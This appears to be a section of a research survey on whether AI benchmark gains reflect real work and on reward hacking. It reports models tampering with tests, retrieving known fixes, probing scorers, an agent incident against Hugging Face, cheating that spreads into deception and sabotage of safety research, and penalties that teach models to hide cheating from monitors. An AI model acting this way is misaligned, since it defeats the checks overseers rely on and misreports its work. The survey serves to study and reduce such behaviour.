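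Whether the gap is growing depends on which success rate you use. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October, which fits Naam's claim that performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts. But the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown nearly fourfold. By the 50% measure, performance on real work is improving fast, though more slowly than performance on the benchmark.

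Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could explain part of the rise in its figures. If researchers learned to assign only tasks that agents handle well, success rates would rise even with the same model. If they began assigning more ambitious tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

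### Which work do the agents do well?

AI agents' success rates at OpenAI varied a great deal with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

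Some of the lowest figures are for programming, the skill that SWE-bench and most of METR's tasks are supposed to measure. But writing software to run a large model efficiently has little in common with fixing a small bug in Django, because the software has to work with many other systems, and a change that passes its tests may still be too slow.

TechRadar reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and said the agents lacked research taste.

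Some of these differences are built into METR's tests. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real ones. None involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished a single mistake. All had to be automatically gradable, which tends to rule out open-ended work. Lee points out that workplace goals may also change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

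### METR's tasks that need judgement

METR included some tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. In one, it asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

This contrasts sharply with the week-long software tasks and fits the way companies train the models, with automatic graders. A program can check within minutes whether a bug is gone, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was worth choosing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

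Designing a useful test of AI is hard, though, and many human proposals would fail too. METR's staff were also judging work in their own speciality, where they are probably harder to please than most customers. So the result is better evidence that AI couldn't yet replace METR's researchers than that it lacked judgement altogether.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI ran a similar check by giving six models everyday tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Epoch built that index from benchmarks, so it had no obvious interest in showing that the top models fell short in practice.

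Customers noticed a related problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had just introduced with a series of record scores. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi writes that the model is very good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Zvi found that most of the feedback on the model was negative, although complaints collected by a blogger aren't a representative sample. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

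### Signs of real improvement

Several of the results above suggest that benchmark gains don't come only from memorised answers and practice on similar tasks, because newer models also did better at work that nobody designed as a test. Success rates at least doubled in seven months on tasks from OpenAI's daily work, and maintainers saw better code from newer models.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a live research project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In 2026, METR had six AI models try to improve on the volunteers' current record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made it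 about 1.5% faster.

Those gains are small. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would have achieved roughly 4%. The models were more cost-effective than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best model. Still, the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and the models couldn't have memorized a solution because none existed. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be used, although many weren't very original.

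Agents have also completed some very large projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions a web browser, a C compiler, and the conversion of a huge game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the models' measured time horizons would have suggested. However, all three projects had very clear specifications, so an agent could check its work at every step against an existing game or the rules of a language, much as it could against a set of tests.

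OpenAI's researchers act as if the agents are useful. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. OpenAI pays for its researchers' agents and earns its money by selling agents, so the poll is weaker evidence than a similar one at an ordinary company would be. The usage figures also don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

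### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

METR tried to answer that question at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its researchers had access to unpublished models' test scores, data on computing and training, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

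The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the blogger Zvi, who quotes the report at length. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to its use of AI in research, but with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. That would be a large effect on real work with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

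In informal Slack polls, the staff themselves gave much higher estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because someone who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had also thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

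The study is somewhat circular as evidence that scores carry over to real work, because it measures progress by scores. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check. If Anthropic had bought many more training environments that resemble those tasks, the index would have risen faster without an equal improvement elsewhere. METR accepts that the index may exaggerate real progress for this reason, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, such as further automation of research.

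Others explain the acceleration differently. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

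Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full report ran to about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the redacted parts, which they did. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, told critics much the same and called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

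## Does selecting models by task outcomes encourage reward hacking?

Most agentic benchmarks grade the result of an attempt and largely ignore how the model reached it. A model that copies the answer or tampers with the tests can therefore earn the same credit as one that does the work. Reward hacking means getting a high grade in ways like these, which defeat the purpose of the task.

Developers may encourage reward hacking without meaning to. During training, they reward attempts that pass. They may then release the checkpoint with the highest score, and buy or build more of the training tasks that raised it. If some graders accept improper solutions and nobody checks how the models passed, these choices will favour models that cheat.

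Developers have published accounts of choosing models and tasks by score, and auditors have found graders that accept wrong or copied work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a large case from June 2026. The coding company Cursor had a language model review 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Cursor develops its own models, and the reviewing model may have made mistakes, but even half that rate would be a serious problem for the score.

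There is also direct evidence that training can reinforce cheating, but it is an inference that choosing checkpoints or training tasks by score reinforces it too.

### How training can reinforce cheating

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a training task, as in Lv and colleagues' project, and one passes by cheating. How strongly training favours that attempt depends on how the seven honest attempts score.

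| Honest attempts that pass | Average reward | Cheating attempt compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 7 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 of 7 | 0.375 | +0.625 |
| 0 of 7 | 0.125 | +0.875 |

On an easy task, cheating brings no advantage, so training doesn't reinforce it. But if no honest attempt passes, cheating is the only behaviour that training reinforces. By this reasoning, a model is most likely to learn to cheat from very hard tasks and from tasks with faulty tests that reject correct work.

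A small advantage can build up over many rounds. If each round raised the odds of cheating by 1%, a model that initially cheated in 1 of every 1,000 attempts would cheat in about 95% of attempts after 1,000 rounds. Real training won't follow such a neat curve, but rare cheating could become common in the same way.

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new forms of cheating that appeared during training on software tasks. The team had removed later fixes from the projects' histories beforehand, but as the model became more capable, it learned other ways to retrieve the answers. The team then blocked these methods and told the model whenever it tried something prohibited. Team members read attempts made with the block in place and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. The average attempt also grew from 50 to 130 turns during this training, which the team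 interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar tendency in an experiment with the model Qwen3-32B on tasks whose histories still contained the fixes. Xiaomi cleaned its own training tasks and says repeated checks found no reward hacking in its model. Neither company gives a cheating rate, but both had little reason to invent a fault in their own training.

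### Do models cheat more after reinforcement learning?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, each an earlier model and a version trained with further reinforcement learning. The models worked in eight settings where they could score well by doing something improper. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale.

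The later model cheated more in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain part of this, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a wider gap between two DeepSeek models built from the same base model. The cheating rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

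*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning because it measures the same model before and after that stage. Qwen3-8B's cheating rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, was 3% after it learned from examples and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning in a different environment. The cheating therefore carried over to new tasks, although the model was small and the training environment was built for studying cheating.

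This doesn't explain every case of cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR's August 2026 investigation concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked. That doesn't establish that training on benchmarks was the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for independent investigations into how training and deployment produce such motives.

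### The weaker pressure of choosing a checkpoint

Training may adjust a model a thousand times. A developer chooses the final checkpoint once, and can only choose from what training has produced.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that are equally good at honest work. Cheating adds an average of two percentage points to their scores, with a standard deviation of one point between checkpoints, and luck adds variation with the same standard deviation. On average, cheating would then account for about 3.3 points of the highest-scoring checkpoint's result, instead of two. Selecting that checkpoint therefore favors cheating, but the effect is far smaller than training could have over many rounds.

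Choosing training tasks by score could matter more, because each choice leads to further training. If a batch of tasks has a grader that accepts cheating, the model may learn to cheat on the benchmark as well. Its score would then rise, and the developer would order more tasks of that kind. SWE-smith compares training data by benchmark score, but nothing in its results suggests that cheating influenced the choice.

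None of these experiments isolates the effect of choosing a checkpoint. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after training, and left how cheating develops in between to later work. Rogero cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly sided with the grader over the user during training, but that concerns training rather than selection. A developer could test the effect of selection by comparing how often the highest-scoring checkpoints from a single training run cheat with how often the others do.

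### Measuring cheating with impossible tasks

A passing grade on an ordinary task doesn't show whether the model cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They had a language model alter the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. In some tasks, they changed one expected result, for example requiring a function to return 3 when it should return 2. In others, they kept the correct test and added a second one that contradicted it. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task that the original human fix could still pass.

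The instructions told the models to follow the task description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to change the tests, so any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result.

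ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when it can't pass the tests honestly, which is the situation where training would reward cheating most. Most ordinary SWE-bench tasks can be solved honestly, so the 76% figure for GPT-5 doesn't mean that it cheated on 76% of the ordinary tasks it passed. ImpossibleBench also let models read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, whereas SWE-bench normally hides its tests and allows one submission.

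### METR's counts and the effect of difficulty

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating on tasks that did have honest solutions. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out to about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

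METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to get around and may have prompted it to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the scaffolds differed. Both counts could be too low, since METR's detection methods sometimes missed cases. METR removes the cheats it finds from its published results, so these rates don't translate directly into inflated time horizons.

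Although human testers could earn bonuses, METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. People have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few had done.

Thaman tested 13 models and then made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat. The cheating rate rose for every model, including o3, which went from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't cheated on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Those two increases could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain increases in all 13 models by chance.

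In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly every model searched the environment for the answers to hard programming tasks, even though it contained none. These attempts were most common on the hardest tasks. Gui believes the models learned this behavior in training environments that leaked answers. That fits what Alibaba and Xiaomi saw, but the records of the attempts can't show where the behavior came from.

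### Do newer models cheat less?

Anthropic's system cards report how often Claude models cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking* (2026), an outside reader's notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives its rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, the rates were 13.3% for Mythos Preview and 24.0% for Opus 4.6. The newer model cheated less on both, but 37.5% is still a high rate.

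On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published much lower cheating rates for some newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that Gray Swan says it pays for the tests itself.

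Three months earlier, CAIS had found far more cheating with its CheatBench. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate of the models tested, cheating in 48.2% of trials, while Grok 4.6 cheated in 81.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks but in all the tasks that involved writing complex reports or answering knowledge questions.

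The tests differ too much to show that OpenAI cut cheating from 48.2% to 0.8% in three months. CAIS left a file containing the answer in each task and didn't explicitly forbid the models to use it. Some people would call using such a file resourceful, at least in an ordinary job. CAIS also tested an earlier version of Astra.

Other results depend just as heavily on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Kimi K2.5 took them least often (20.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 most often (76.1%). According to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's, and that every model it tested for this had tried to cheat.

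Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat less. In Cursor's data, more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models, but on the benchmark SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Developers can train models to do well on a cheating benchmark without changing how the models behave elsewhere.

### Does learned cheating spread to other misconduct?

Cheating on a programming test may do little harm in itself. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in coding environments also started to misbehave in other situations.

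Rogero reports that learning to cheat drastically increased a model's deception, interference with monitoring, and sabotage of safety research. Anthropic then trained the model on human feedback, which stopped the bad behaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. This is evidence that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour under some conditions, but not that every model that cheats on a benchmark will sabotage research.

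A countermeasure called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that cheating is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following its instructions, so it doesn't learn to defy them. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it. It also isn't meant to stop cheating during training, so the developer still has to fix the graders.

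### What reduces cheating?

Telling a model not to cheat has had very uneven results. METR tried several instructions with o3 on one RE-Bench task, running each 20 times. Rogero reports METR's results, in which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the rise to 95% may be due to chance. The model seemed to understand the rule, since when METR showed it one of its plans to cheat and asked whether the plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

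Some instructions reduce cheating much more than others. Zhong and colleagues compared a loose prompt, which asked the model to pass all the tests, with a strict one, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating, but a similar change had a much smaller effect on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

| Countermeasure | Model and test | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | Source |
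| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Please do not cheat" | o3, one RE-Bench task | 80% | 80% | Rogero |
| Strict instead of loose prompt | GPT-5, impossible LiveCodeBench tasks | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instead of loose prompt | GPT-5, impossible SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Prompt against cheating | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
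| Prompt against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, impossible SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Better-protected environment | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% | Thaman |

In BAITBENCH, a prompt that stressed valid results lowered cheating by only 6.2 percentage points, from a rate above 50%. Letting models end a task by asking for a person helped more. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, o3's cheating fell from 49% to 12%, and GPT-5's fell by a similar amount. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reward stopping, although OSWorld gives credit for it on its 30 impossible tasks.

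Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, because models couldn't see the wrong results that the tests required. But models did worse on the original SWE-bench tasks without the tests to guide them. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and stopped some of the cheating, especially by Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. Neither measure stops a model from finding the original fix elsewhere.

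Thaman's stricter environment limited which files the models could reach, protected the grading program and checked each step. Cheating fell by 88%, while the share of tasks the models completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Models evidently didn't need to cheat to do most of these tasks. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler ways to cheat, unless the graders keep improving.

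Penalising cheating during training is riskier. A developer can have another model monitor for cheating and lower the reward when it finds some, but cheating that the monitor misses still gets the full reward, so training can favour cheating that is harder to detect. On ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, monitors caught only 42% to 65% of cheats. METR points to evidence from OpenAI that models penalised in this way sometimes learned to cheat less visibly. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the grader and then fixing the grader, without penalising the model.

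A developer could also use the monitor when choosing a checkpoint, by counting every cheat it finds as a failure. This would remove some of the advantage of cheating. It would probably also do less to teach models to hide their cheating than a penalty in every round of training would, because choosing among 20 finished checkpoints gives a model far fewer chances to adapt.
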